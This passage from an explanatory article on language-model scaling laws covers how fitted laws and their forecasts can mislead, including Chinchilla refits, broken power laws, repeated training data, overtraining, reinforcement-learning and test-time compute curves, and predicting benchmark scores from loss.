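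For each ladder, they fitted the additive law by the usual search, from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other values of the law's five numbers that fitted at least as well, and took the highest and lowest forecasts these gave at 300 times the largest run. Depending on the ladder, the two forecasts differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

These gaps are much smaller in terms of loss. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, increasing compute 14-fold from 300 times that of the largest Chinchilla run in the table lowers the loss by about 4%, and increasing it 146-fold lowers the loss by about 6%. A developer who only wants a rough idea of the loss may find this acceptable, but someone who has to budget for a target loss will not.

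The factors of 14 to 146 may also overstate or understate the true spread. The usual search left fitting errors between 2% and 180% above the true minimum, so a better search would rule out some of the extreme curves. But it was impractical for Mlodozeniec and Frei to run the exhaustive method on five-number laws at such tight tolerances, so they found the extreme forecasts with an ordinary local search, which may have missed even more extreme ones. Nobody yet knows how much of the spread would remain after a perfect search.

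Marin's accurate forecast for its largest Delphi run is consistent with the wide envelope for that ladder, because the forecast came from one procedure. Other curves that fit the small runs about equally well would have given worse forecasts, and the fitting error alone gave no reason to reject them. The success is some evidence for Marin's procedure as a whole, including its choice of runs and formula, but one accurate forecast can't show how often the procedure would succeed.

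### What happened when others refitted Chinchilla

In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues tried to reproduce the additive law that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to the Chinchilla runs, using losses recovered from the vector graphics in the original paper's figures. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei's summary, the published coefficients fitted the reconstructed data poorly and had implausibly narrow confidence intervals.

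The intervals came from bootstrapping, a method that refits the law many times to random resamples of the runs and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the narrow intervals to a search that stopped too early in these refits. If a search barely moves from its starting values, every resample gives nearly the same answer, and the result looks much more certain than it is. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) add in *(Mis)Fitting* that Besiroglu and colleagues then tried to improve the fit by starting from the published coefficients and changing parts of the procedure.

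The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters held up better than the coefficients. Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2025 that it is fairly robust to such discrepancies. The recommendation concerns the scales developers were already using, and it depends on the balance between the size and data terms. The loss floor doesn't affect it, because the floor is the same however compute is split between parameters and data.

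Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the ratio by fitting a parabola to loss against model size for each compute budget and taking its lowest point as the best size. The real curve isn't a parabola, and Czech and colleagues showed in 2026 that this mismatch can bias the estimate, for example when the tested sizes cover a wide range or lie mostly on one side of the minimum.

Outsiders often lack the information to check a fit. Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 gave a quantified law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code, and 17 provided the scores or model checkpoints. Many didn't state how many data points they used for each law. Those that did used from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50.

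That is very little data for a law with five unknown numbers, especially when many of the runs are close in size. Most of the surveyed papers also trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude beyond the data a law stays accurate, or how wide a range of compute the data should cover.

### Formulas with bends

Forecasts disagree partly because they use different formulas. On logarithmic axes, a power law with a floor can only flatten as scale grows, but measured performance sometimes starts improving faster or gets worse for a while.

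Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws with smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one break, it is:

L = E + A·x^(-a)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-c·f)

E, A and a are the floor, coefficient and exponent, as before. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Far below the break, x/d is tiny, so the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law. Far above it, the bracket is close to (x/d)^(1/f). Raising this to the power -c·f gives (x/d)^(-c), so the exponent of the whole curve becomes a + c. After the break, the curve is steeper if c is positive and flatter if c is negative, and the loss rises if c < -a.

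Each break in a scaling law adds three parameters, so a law with one break has six and a law with two has nine. A small set of training runs doesn't provide enough data to fit many breaks.

Caballero and colleagues used a public collection of scaling data to fit the formula to smaller scales and test it on larger ones. The formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks. The next best formula was the most accurate on 14% and 10%.

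The broken law's advantage was small for ordinary language-model loss. The collection includes five language models of different sizes, each trained on increasing amounts of data. On these, the standard law with a floor had extrapolation errors between 0.03% and 0.17%, and the broken law had errors between 0.04% and 0.10%. Without a floor, the errors were between 0.6% and 1.7%, so most of the improvement came from including a floor.

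Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that, with enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that the formula is right. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest runs available for fitting and using the number that best predicts those runs.

### Why a bend can come without warning

A formula that can describe a bend in a curve may not predict it in advance. Caballero and colleagues trained a very small transformer to add four-digit numbers and averaged more than 1,000 training runs at each dataset size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fitted data extended to at least 720 examples, well past the bend.

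Even with noise-free data simulated from the fitted curve, accurate extrapolation required points at dataset sizes of 415 examples or more, almost exactly at the break. Training more models at smaller dataset sizes would therefore not have made the extrapolation accurate.

Suppose a break lies at ten times the largest run and raises the exponent by 0.1, so that in the formula c = 0.1 and, at the largest run, x/d = 0.1. If the break is gradual, with f = 1, it has already lowered the part of the loss above the floor by about 1% at the largest run. A careful researcher might just detect that, although a small change in the fitted floor or exponent could also account for it. If the break is sharp, with f = 0.2, the effect is about 0.00002%, which is too small for any training run to reveal. Curves with sharp breaks at twenty, fifty or a thousand times the largest run, or with no break at all,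 would therefore fit the data equally well.

A fit can therefore only describe a bend that has already begun to affect the measurements. To predict a later bend, a researcher needs other information, such as when the supply of new training text will run out.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a later paper by Caballero and colleagues, extends the approach to several quantities that change at once, such as model size, dataset size and training steps. The formula can also describe settings like the learning rate, where an increase first improves performance and then worsens it. The paper reports considerably more accurate extrapolation than with other formulas. The limit on predicting sharp breaks still applies, because extra variables don't add information about scales that nobody has tried.

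### A comparison on robot models

People who propose a formula usually test it on data they know well, so comparisons by others are useful. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) compared four formulas while developing world models for robots. These models predict how a camera's view will change after a robot acts, using a compressed numerical form of the view instead of pixels. The researchers trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using up to 9.5 × 10^22 operations.

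They kept the lowest error at each compute budget, fitted each formula to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and predicted the results for the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. The two test sets were DROID, from a real robot, and RoboCasa, from a simulator. Forecast errors here are in the same units as the models' own prediction error, which was around 0.2.

| Formula | Forecast error on DROID | Forecast error on RoboCasa |
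| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law with a floor | 0.0020 | 0.0037 |
| Power law with a changing exponent | 0.0006 | 0.0014 |
| Broken law, one break | 0.0010 | 0.0018 |
| Unified law, one break | 0.0014 | 0.0057 |

The broken law roughly halved the error of the standard power law on both test sets. The unified law did better than the standard law on DROID but worse on RoboCasa, which gives mixed support to the claim that it is more accurate. The best results came from a formula whose exponent changes steadily with the logarithm of compute, L = E + A·C^(α - γ·ln C), where C is compute and α and γ are fitted numbers.

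Zholus and colleagues chose the winning formula because it did best on the 4-billion and 8-billion models, so its low error on those models is partly due to that selection. A clean test would need another, larger run that was not used to choose the formula.

The winning formula also goes wrong when extrapolated to less compute. With the fitted values for both test sets, it implies that more compute makes the models worse below about 10^18 operations, which is only about 20 times less than the smallest training budget in the data, 2 × 10^19. The formula describes the data well within their range, but there is no particular reason to trust its shape far outside that range in either direction.

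The estimated floor depends heavily on the formula. On RoboCasa, the standard law puts it at 0.075 and the changing-exponent law puts it at 0.171. Under the standard law, a run with twice the compute of the largest model would have an error below 0.171, which is impossible at any scale under the changing-exponent law. The broken law also gave a floor of about 0.17, and Zholus and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that their models were close to the best that their current training and data allow. This is reasonable evidence, since the changing-exponent and broken laws also forecast the larger models' errors better than the standard law did. But these two formulas can bend in similar ways and were fitted to the same runs, so their estimates aren't independent.

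### Forecasts with intervals

A Bayesian fit handles the ambiguity by assigning a probability to each of many possible curves. The researcher first chooses a prior, which is how plausible each combination of floor, coefficient and exponent seems before looking at the data. Each curve's probability is then updated according to how well the curve matches the measurements. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the match contributes a factor of exp(-S/2), where S is calculated by dividing each error by the typical noise, squaring the results and adding them up.

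For example, suppose a researcher considers only the 1.80 curve and the 1.50 curve and starts with even odds. She trains four models, at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and the measured losses fall exactly on the 1.80 curve. With noise of 1%, S is 0 for the 1.80 curve and about 2.1 for the 1.50 curve, so the probabilities become about 74% and 26%. Her forecast for x = 1,000,000 is a 74% chance of 1.95 and a 26% chance of 1.85. If she cuts the noise to 0.5%, S for the 1.50 curve rises to 8.4 and the probability of the 1.80 curve rises to over 98%.

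A real analysis spreads the probability over a continuous range of curves and reports, say, the interval that contains 90% of it. This is more useful than a single number because it shows a developer the chance that a planned run will miss its target. The distribution can also guide further experiments. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (2026), which Mlodozeniec and Frei discuss, uses an approximate distribution to choose the training run expected to reduce uncertainty at the target scale the most for its cost.

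The reliability of the intervals depends on the assumptions behind them. When the data barely constrain the floor, its estimate depends largely on the prior, so two researchers with different priors can get quite different forecasts from the same runs. An analysis that includes only power laws with a floor also gives no probability to a later break. Researchers should therefore test the intervals on larger runs, as with single forecasts. If the 90% intervals contain far fewer than 90% of the results, they are too narrow.

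### How to test a forecast

The following procedure checks a loss forecast within a single recipe. It uses runs that a developer would mostly train anyway.

1. Hold out the largest runs. Many statistical tests withhold runs at random, but these lie between other runs in the fit, so predicting them only tests interpolation. Both made-up curves would pass such a test to within about 1.2%. It's best to hold out two groups. The researcher uses one to choose the formula, and looks at the other, which contains the very largest runs, only once at the end. Lourie and colleagues divided their model sizes in this way. (Backtests of trends over time work on a similar principle, with later dates in place of larger runs.)

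2. Refit while dropping the smallest runs. If the formula is right, the estimates should become noisier but not drift steadily in one direction. Suppose someone fits a straight line on logarithmic axes, with no floor, to the 1.80 curve at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The fitted exponent is 0.043, and the forecast at x = 1,000,000 is 1.63. Without the smallest run, these become 0.038 and 1.71. Without the two smallest, they become 0.033 and 1.77. The true value is 1.95. Each refit moves the forecast towards it, which is a clear sign that the line has the wrong shape. Small runs may also be unrepresentative for other reasons, such as poor tuning or a break just above them.

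3. Look for curvature in the residuals, which are the differences between the measured losses and the fitted ones. They should scatter without a pattern. In the straight-line example, they are about +1.2%, -1.3%, -1.1% and +1.2% from the smallest run to the largest. An average error of just over 1% looks respectable, but the measured losses are above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. This curve will stay above the line as compute grows, and by x = 1,000,000 the line's forecast is 16% too low.

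4. Repeat some of the runs with new random seeds. A seed determines the model's initial weights or the order of its training data, so changing it shows how much the loss varies by chance. In the four published ladders that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, each loss came from a single run with one seed for each of these. Without repeats, a researcher can't tell whether a 1% residual is noise or curvature. Averaging four runs halves the random error, which in the Bayesian example is enough to separate the two curves. Refitting the law to different sets of seeds also shows how far chance alone moves the forecast.

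5. Report a range. It should cover all the fits that match the data about as well as the best one, for every formula that predicted the held-out runs acceptably. The researcher should state the range in compute as well as in loss. If the researcher fixed the floor in advance, the range should include results for other plausible floors.

6. Compare the extrapolation factor in the test with the one the forecast needs. This factor is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. Suppose a ladder reaches 10^21 operations, and a law fitted to runs of up to 10^20 correctly predicts the largest one. The test covered a factor of 10. A forecast for a run of 10^24 operations, made from the full ladder, needs a factor of 1,000.

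The last comparison matters because errors grow as a forecast extends further beyond the fitted data. The 1.80 and 1.50 curves are 1.5% apart at ten times the fitted range and 5% apart at a thousand times. If the noise is around 1%, a held-out run at ten times the range might not be enough to distinguish the curves. To test a factor of 1,000 with the same ladder, the researcher would have to fit the law only to runs of up to 10^18 operations, which may be too small or too few to give a usable fit.

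Even a test over the full factor of 1,000 covers smaller scales than the forecast does. A law that held from 10^18 to 10^21 operations could still fail between 10^21 and 10^24 if, for example, the developer ran out of new text and had to repeat old text. A larger run reveals this kind of failure only if it is large enough for the new limit to affect the results.

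## What happens to the curves when the training method changes?

A scaling law describes one training method, so a developer who changes the method has to find out how much of the old fit still holds. Sometimes a small correction is enough, but in other cases the old curve's predictions get worse as models get larger.

### Shifted curves and changed curves

Suppose a new optimiser lowers the coefficient of the made-up curve L = 1.80 + 1.20·x^(-0.15) from 1.20 to 1.12 and leaves the floor and exponent unchanged. At every scale, the old optimiser would then need about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss as the new one. On a logarithmic compute axis, this shifts the curve sideways. One well-tuned run with the new optimiser would be enough to correct the old fit.

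If the optimiser instead raises the exponent from 0.15 to 0.16, the improvement at x = 1,000 is also worth about 1.6 times the compute, so a developer can't distinguish the two cases from a single run of that size. But the improvement is worth 2.5 times the compute at x = 1,000,000 and 4 times at a billion. To find out whether the curve has shifted or its exponent has changed, the developer has to run the new recipe at two or more widely separated sizes and see whether the advantage stays constant.

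A new training method can also change the curve's shape by shifting the level where it flattens out or adding a term to its formula. A method that helps small models may then hurt large ones.

### Repeating the training data

The standard two-variable law uses D for the number of training tokens and assumes that all of them are new to the model. A developer who runs out of text has to train on the same data several times, and each pass is called an epoch.

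In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues replaced D with a smaller number, the effective amount of data:

D_eff = U·(1 + r·(1 - e^(-(R - 1)/r)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of epochs, and r is a fitted constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With r = 15, for example, 4 epochs count as 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 count as 10.5, and the total can't exceed 16 however often the text is repeated. In the experiments, up to about four epochs were nearly as good as fresh text.

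The weakness of this formula is that repetition can become useless but never harmful. Real models overfit, meaning that they learn details of the repeated text that don't help with new text, and their loss on held-out text can rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured this cost directly. They fitted the standard law to runs with a single epoch, used it to predict the other runs as if every repeated token were new, and looked at the error. The error grew faster than the number of extra epochs, and it was worse for larger models and smaller datasets. Their simplest formula adds one term to the standard law:

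L = E + A/N^a + B/(U·R)^b + P·(R - 1)·N/U

P is the only new number to fit. A version with four new numbers lets the penalty grow nonlinearly.

They tested the four-number version by training the models it recommended and the models the older formulas recommended. The table shows the results with 500 million unique tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Formula | Recommendation and perplexity at 10^19 operations | Recommendation and perplexity at 2 × 10^19 operations |
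| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard law | 390 million parameters, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 700 million parameters, 10 epochs: 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 550 million parameters, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 950 million parameters, 7 epochs: 19.34 |
| Overfitting penalty | 700 million parameters, 5 epochs: 18.48 | 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

A developer who followed either older formula would have doubled the compute and got a worse model. This is stronger evidence than a close fit, because the formulas were used to choose the runs in advance. The models were still small, though, and the fitted data went up to only a billion parameters and 16 epochs.

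Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended the opposite, smaller models and more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to Muennighoff's use of a base law fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. Muennighoff and Hoffmann used the same text collection, but the borrowed coefficients explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff's single-epoch losses, compared with 99% after a refit. With the refitted law, Muennighoff's analysis agreed with Lovelace's. So a fit may not carry over to another laboratory's training recipe, even when no data is repeated.

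Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, estimated the value of repeated text without relying on a fitted law for that value. For each model size, they measured how loss falls with fresh data, then found how much fresh text would have given the same loss as a run on repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. By eight epochs, the average value of repeated tokens had fallen to zero or below at 5 training tokens per parameter, but was still about 0.65 at 300.

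They also compared the loss with that of an equally long run on fresh text. The extra loss was about 0.0203·z^1.07 bits per byte of text, where z = (R - 1)·N/U for a model with N parameters trained for R passes through U unique tokens. For a 300-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens in total, this formula gives an extra loss of about 0.01 for four passes through 1.5 billion unique tokens and about 0.29 for sixteen passes through 375 million.

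No single number of epochs is best for every model and dataset. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they increased the unique data in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near 4 on web text.

An additive penalty fitted the 175 grid runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for the effective-data formula. However, the penalty's exponent was only about half as large in runs that mixed repeated data with fresh text. The order of repetition also matters, since repeating each portion of the data several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte with the same token counts.

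Repetition therefore changes the curve's shape, but a developer with a good single-epoch fit can keep that fit and measure only the penalty. This doesn't work if other parts of the training method also change. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters during training, cut P by about 70% but raised the loss in single-epoch runs, so they had to refit the whole law. The refitted law predicted roughly where strong weight decay would start to help. With 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, strong weight decay lowered perplexity from 18.16 to 16.63.

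### Training far past the compute-optimal point

A developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and train it on far more than the usual 20 or so tokens per parameter. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

A compute law fitted to models with the best split between parameters and tokens doesn't apply to an overtrained model, but the two-variable law still can. Videau and colleagues' coupled version stayed accurate on withheld runs at up to 158 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's grid of runs went up to 300 tokens per parameter, and a standard law with a repetition penalty fit them without a separate formula for overtrained models. Because that law was fitted to finished runs of small models, its accuracy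 is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The highest ratios in both studies were well below Llama 3's.

The larger problem is that pretraining loss may stop predicting how well the finished model performs. After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. The model had improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on several standard tests than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion.

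To find out why, they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models trained for different lengths of time. The longer a model had trained, the more the same noise raised its loss. Fine-tuning had a similar effect when they kept its learning rate fixed. At first the benefit of extra pretraining exceeds the damage from later changes to the parameters, but eventually the damage grows faster.

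Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicts that training a billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion lowers its loss by only about 0.01. If the extra training also makes the model slightly more fragile, the damage from fine-tuning could easily outweigh that gain. A developer who relies on the law for pretraining loss could therefore train for too long even if the law is accurate.

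No formula yet predicts this turning point for a new model. Springer and colleagues didn't see one in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, a much lower ratio of data to model size. Their OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run, so each had a different learning rate, but the same pattern appeared in small models without this problem.

The learning rate may be an important part of the cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes the loss more sensitive to parameter changes, which worsens forgetting in fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for leaving out this decay, and its experiments include billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. If this is right,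 the turning point depends on the learning rate schedule as well as the amount of data, and a developer who chooses the schedule by pretraining loss alone may get a model that performs worse after fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

A scaling law fitted to pretraining loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which changes both the training process and the measure of progress. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful kinds of answer more likely. The model learns from its own attempts instead of a fixed body of text. Researchers measure its progress by pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 1.

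Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve:

S = S0 + (M - S0)/(1 + (H/C)^k)

S is the pass rate, S0 is its starting value and M is its ceiling. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, measured in hours of processor time. H is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steep the rise is. For one 8-billion-parameter model, the fit gave k = 1.70, which means the model makes 2% of its total gain by a tenth of H and 98% by ten times H.

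They fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8-billion-parameter run, then continued training to 100,000. The later pass rates closely followed the prediction on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training. A larger mixture-of-experts model also followed its curve up to 45,000 GPU-hours, after the curve was fitted to the first 16,000.

An ordinary power law predicted the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter run much less accurately than the S-shaped curve did. The run levelled off near 0.65. The power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 0.74 when the data started at 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve predicted 0.645 in both cases.

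These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate by factors of only 2 and about 2.8, compared with 300 for Marin's largest Delphi forecast. Each also predicts only how a single run will continue, with the model size fixed.

Khatri and colleagues used the curve to compare training methods. Generating answers while training was under way mostly got the model to a similar ceiling sooner. A change that affects only H shifts the curve sideways, so multiplying compute by a constant corrects the old fit. Other changes moved the ceiling itself. Calculating the model's final outputs more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers also raised it but slowed early progress, so a short trial would have favoured shorter answers.

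Even the type of change can depend on the rest of the recipe. When the researchers removed the extra precision from their finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling barely changed, but the larger model did worse.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), however, concludes that researchers can't estimate the ceiling reliably from a partial run unless the run has begun to saturate. It fits a straight line instead, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. The two shapes are hard to tell apart before saturation because the middle of the S-shaped curve is nearly straight on a logarithmic compute axis. With k = 1.70, a model has made 24% of its possible gain at half of H, 50% at H and 76% at twice H, all on a straight line. At four times H, the line through these points reaches 103% of the possible gain, while the S-shaped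 curve reaches 91%.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested both formulas on a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted the formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two formulas were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, a run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code followed the S-shaped curve and levelled off. Forecasts were reliable on mathematics tests but less so on coding and planning.

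The straight line can't continue forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, but it may give the better short-range forecast when a run shows no sign of levelling off. A measure with no upper limit may allow longer-range forecasts. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that agents' average reward didn't improve smoothly with compute, but their Elo rating, a relative score first used for chess players, rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Forecasts of the Elo rating held over increases in compute of up to a hundredfold.

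### Spending more compute on each answer

A training law predicts a single level of performance for a finished model. But a developer can often improve that model's answers by letting it reason for longer, sample several answers, or search through possible steps. Sengupta and colleagues describe methods that give harder questions more compute and cut total compute by a factor of four with no loss of performance.

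Repeated sampling is the easiest case to calculate. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 - (1 - p)^n. With p = 10%, ten attempts raise the chance from 10% to 65%. If a model has no chance on 30% of a test's questions and a 10% chance on the rest, its score levels off near 70% as attempts increase. These figures assume a reliable way to pick out the correct answer. Without one, the score may level off much earlier.

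The sampling curve depends on how the chance of success per attempt varies between questions, and training can change that. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics, probably because it made the model favour some solution methods and neglect others that a few questions needed. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, both rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. A curve measured before reinforcement learning therefore doesn't hold afterwards, and the two curves may cross.

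Developers can also spend more compute on the input. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. A larger version of an image usually gives the model more visual tokens, the pieces in which it processes the picture. They tested 26 models, with language components of 1 to 72 billion parameters, at several image sizes, and fitted this law:

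L = E + A/N^a + B/V^b

L is now the share of wrong answers, N is the size of the language component, and V is the number of visual tokens. The formula matches the standard training law in form, but its typical error was about 4 percentage points, which makes it far less precise than the best laws for training loss.

Questions also differed widely in ways the average curve doesn't show. Zhao and colleagues followed each question across the models in a series and all image sizes. In about 31% of these cases, average accuracy was below 20%. In these cases, the probability models gave the right answer rose by only 0.014 between the quarter of settings with the least compute and the quarter with the most, compared with 0.239 for questions of middling accuracy. This contrast is partly a result of sorting by average accuracy, because a question that improved a lot would usually have a higher average.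 Still, a large share of questions gained little over the tested range, and they were more common in tests of reasoning (42%) than in tests of perception (27%).

The exponent for visual tokens differed by more than a factor of ten between the two model families, InternVL and QwenVL. As images got larger, the number of tokens grew substantially in QwenVL but changed little in InternVL. Under the fitted law, the best use of a fixed budget is a larger language component for InternVL and more visual tokens for QwenVL. Because the exponents differ, a developer can't convert one family's law to the other's by multiplying by a constant and has to measure the new family at several image sizes.

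## Does predicting loss predict what a model can do?

Developers need to forecast more than loss, because users care about whether a model can answer questions or write working code. Researchers can often predict a model's average score across many tests to within a few percentage points, as well as its scores on popular tests where small models already beat guessing. Forecasts for other individual tasks are much less accurate, and nobody has a reliable way to predict an ability that none of the small models have.

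### From compute to loss to score

Researchers usually predict a large model's test score by fitting two curves. The first is a scaling law that predicts loss from compute, and the second predicts the test score from loss. They then put the large model's predicted loss into the second curve to get its predicted score.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three datasets. Their second curve was:

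W = w - k·exp(-g·L)

W is the share of wrong answers, L is the loss on a fixed body of web text, and w, k and g are fitted numbers. Under this formula, the same drop in loss reduces the share of wrong answers more when the loss is already low.

Researchers used runs that took 20 times less compute to predict the 6.9-billion-parameter models' average share of wrong answers on 17 tasks. Depending on the training data, the prediction was off by 0.05%, 0.14% or 2.94% of the measured value. Predictions for single tasks were far worse. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, they were off by 26%, 80% and 82%. An average is easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others.

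Fitting the second curve also required larger models than fitting the first. When Gadre and colleagues left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the smallest of those errors in the average rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

### How the errors combine

The second curve can shrink or magnify an error in the predicted loss. If the loss forecast is off by d, the score forecast is off by about d times the curve's slope, plus any error in the curve itself.

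Suppose a test has four options per question, and its score depends on the loss L as 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + exp(10·(L - 2))). At a loss of 2.4, the score is 26%, barely above guessing, and an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes it by only 0.3 percentage points. At a loss of 2.0, the score is 62.5% and the same error changes it by 3.7 points. If the fitted curve that converts loss to score is also 3 points too high there, the two errors could add up to nearly 7 points, or partly cancel and leave less than 1 point.

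The second curve also has to be extrapolated, because the large model's loss is lower than any loss in the fit. If the small models all lie on the flat part of the curve, their scores provide very little evidence about where the steep part begins.

### Predicting the score directly

A researcher can also fit the score directly to compute, without using the loss. OpenAI did this to forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and registered the forecasts before training finished (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). The team fitted a power law to the average of -ln(pass rate), using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

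The team left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The team had to leave some problems out because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate. If a small model never solves a problem, its measured pass rate is 0, which has no logarithm. The forecast therefore covered only problems that small models sometimes solved.

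Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, applied a similar formula to twelve popular benchmarks:

-ln(Q) = A·C^(-a)

C is training compute, and A and a are fitted numbers. For multiple-choice tests, Q is the score rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. With four options, Q = (score - 0.25)/0.75. The formula has no floor, on the assumption that enough compute would give a perfect score. The paper also has a version for tests with mislabelled questions.

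The table shows a made-up four-option test with A = 4.04 and a = 0.2, where compute is relative to the smallest run.

| Compute | Rescaled score (Q) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.018 | 26.3% |
| 10 | 0.078 | 30.9% |
| 100 | 0.200 | 40.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.362 | 52.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.527 | 64.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.668 | 75.1% |

The score rises slowly, then faster, then slowly again, so two fitted numbers are enough to describe an S-shaped curve.

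Krajewski and colleagues at Apple fitted the law to runs of between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 operations, then predicted the test scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points across tests, with a low of 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) and a high of 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A broken power law had an average error of 2.5 points.

In a separate comparison, the direct power law had an average error of 1.5 points and two versions of the two-step method had errors of 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors compounding between the steps. They implemented the rival methods themselves, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence. The broken law fitted the smaller runs most closely but predicted the larger ones less accurately than the simple law.

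A factor of 6.7 is also a short extrapolation compared with the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's coding forecast.

### Tasks without a clean curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined Gadre's results on all 46 tasks from which Gadre had selected 17. They checked whether each task's score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. The scores closely followed a straight line on 18 tasks, or 39%.

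The paper sorts the other 28 into five groups, in which scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, rose noisily, showed no trend, or rose suddenly along an S-shaped curve. It gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so someone else might count a few more or a few fewer. The 39% describes the shapes of curves fitted to finished models, not the share of forecasts that turned out to be right.

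Small changes in setup could alter the shape of the curve. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues. The two studies shared ten tasks and some training data but differed in details such as architecture, prompt wording and, for some tasks, the number of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's results but followed a clean curve in Magnusson's. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose in both studies, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

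BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in Magnusson's results because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Gadre's models covered a wider range, and a trend appeared. Lourie and colleagues also had to leave out the SIQA test because the answer key in one study's evaluation software had contained errors.

### Why the 39% and the accurate forecasts are compatible

Krajewski and colleagues tested twelve well-known benchmarks. Gadre's 46 tasks included many more unusual ones, such as artificial bracket-matching puzzles. A task on which scores don't improve as models get better is unlikely to become a popular benchmark, so popular benchmarks make tasks in general look more predictable than they are.

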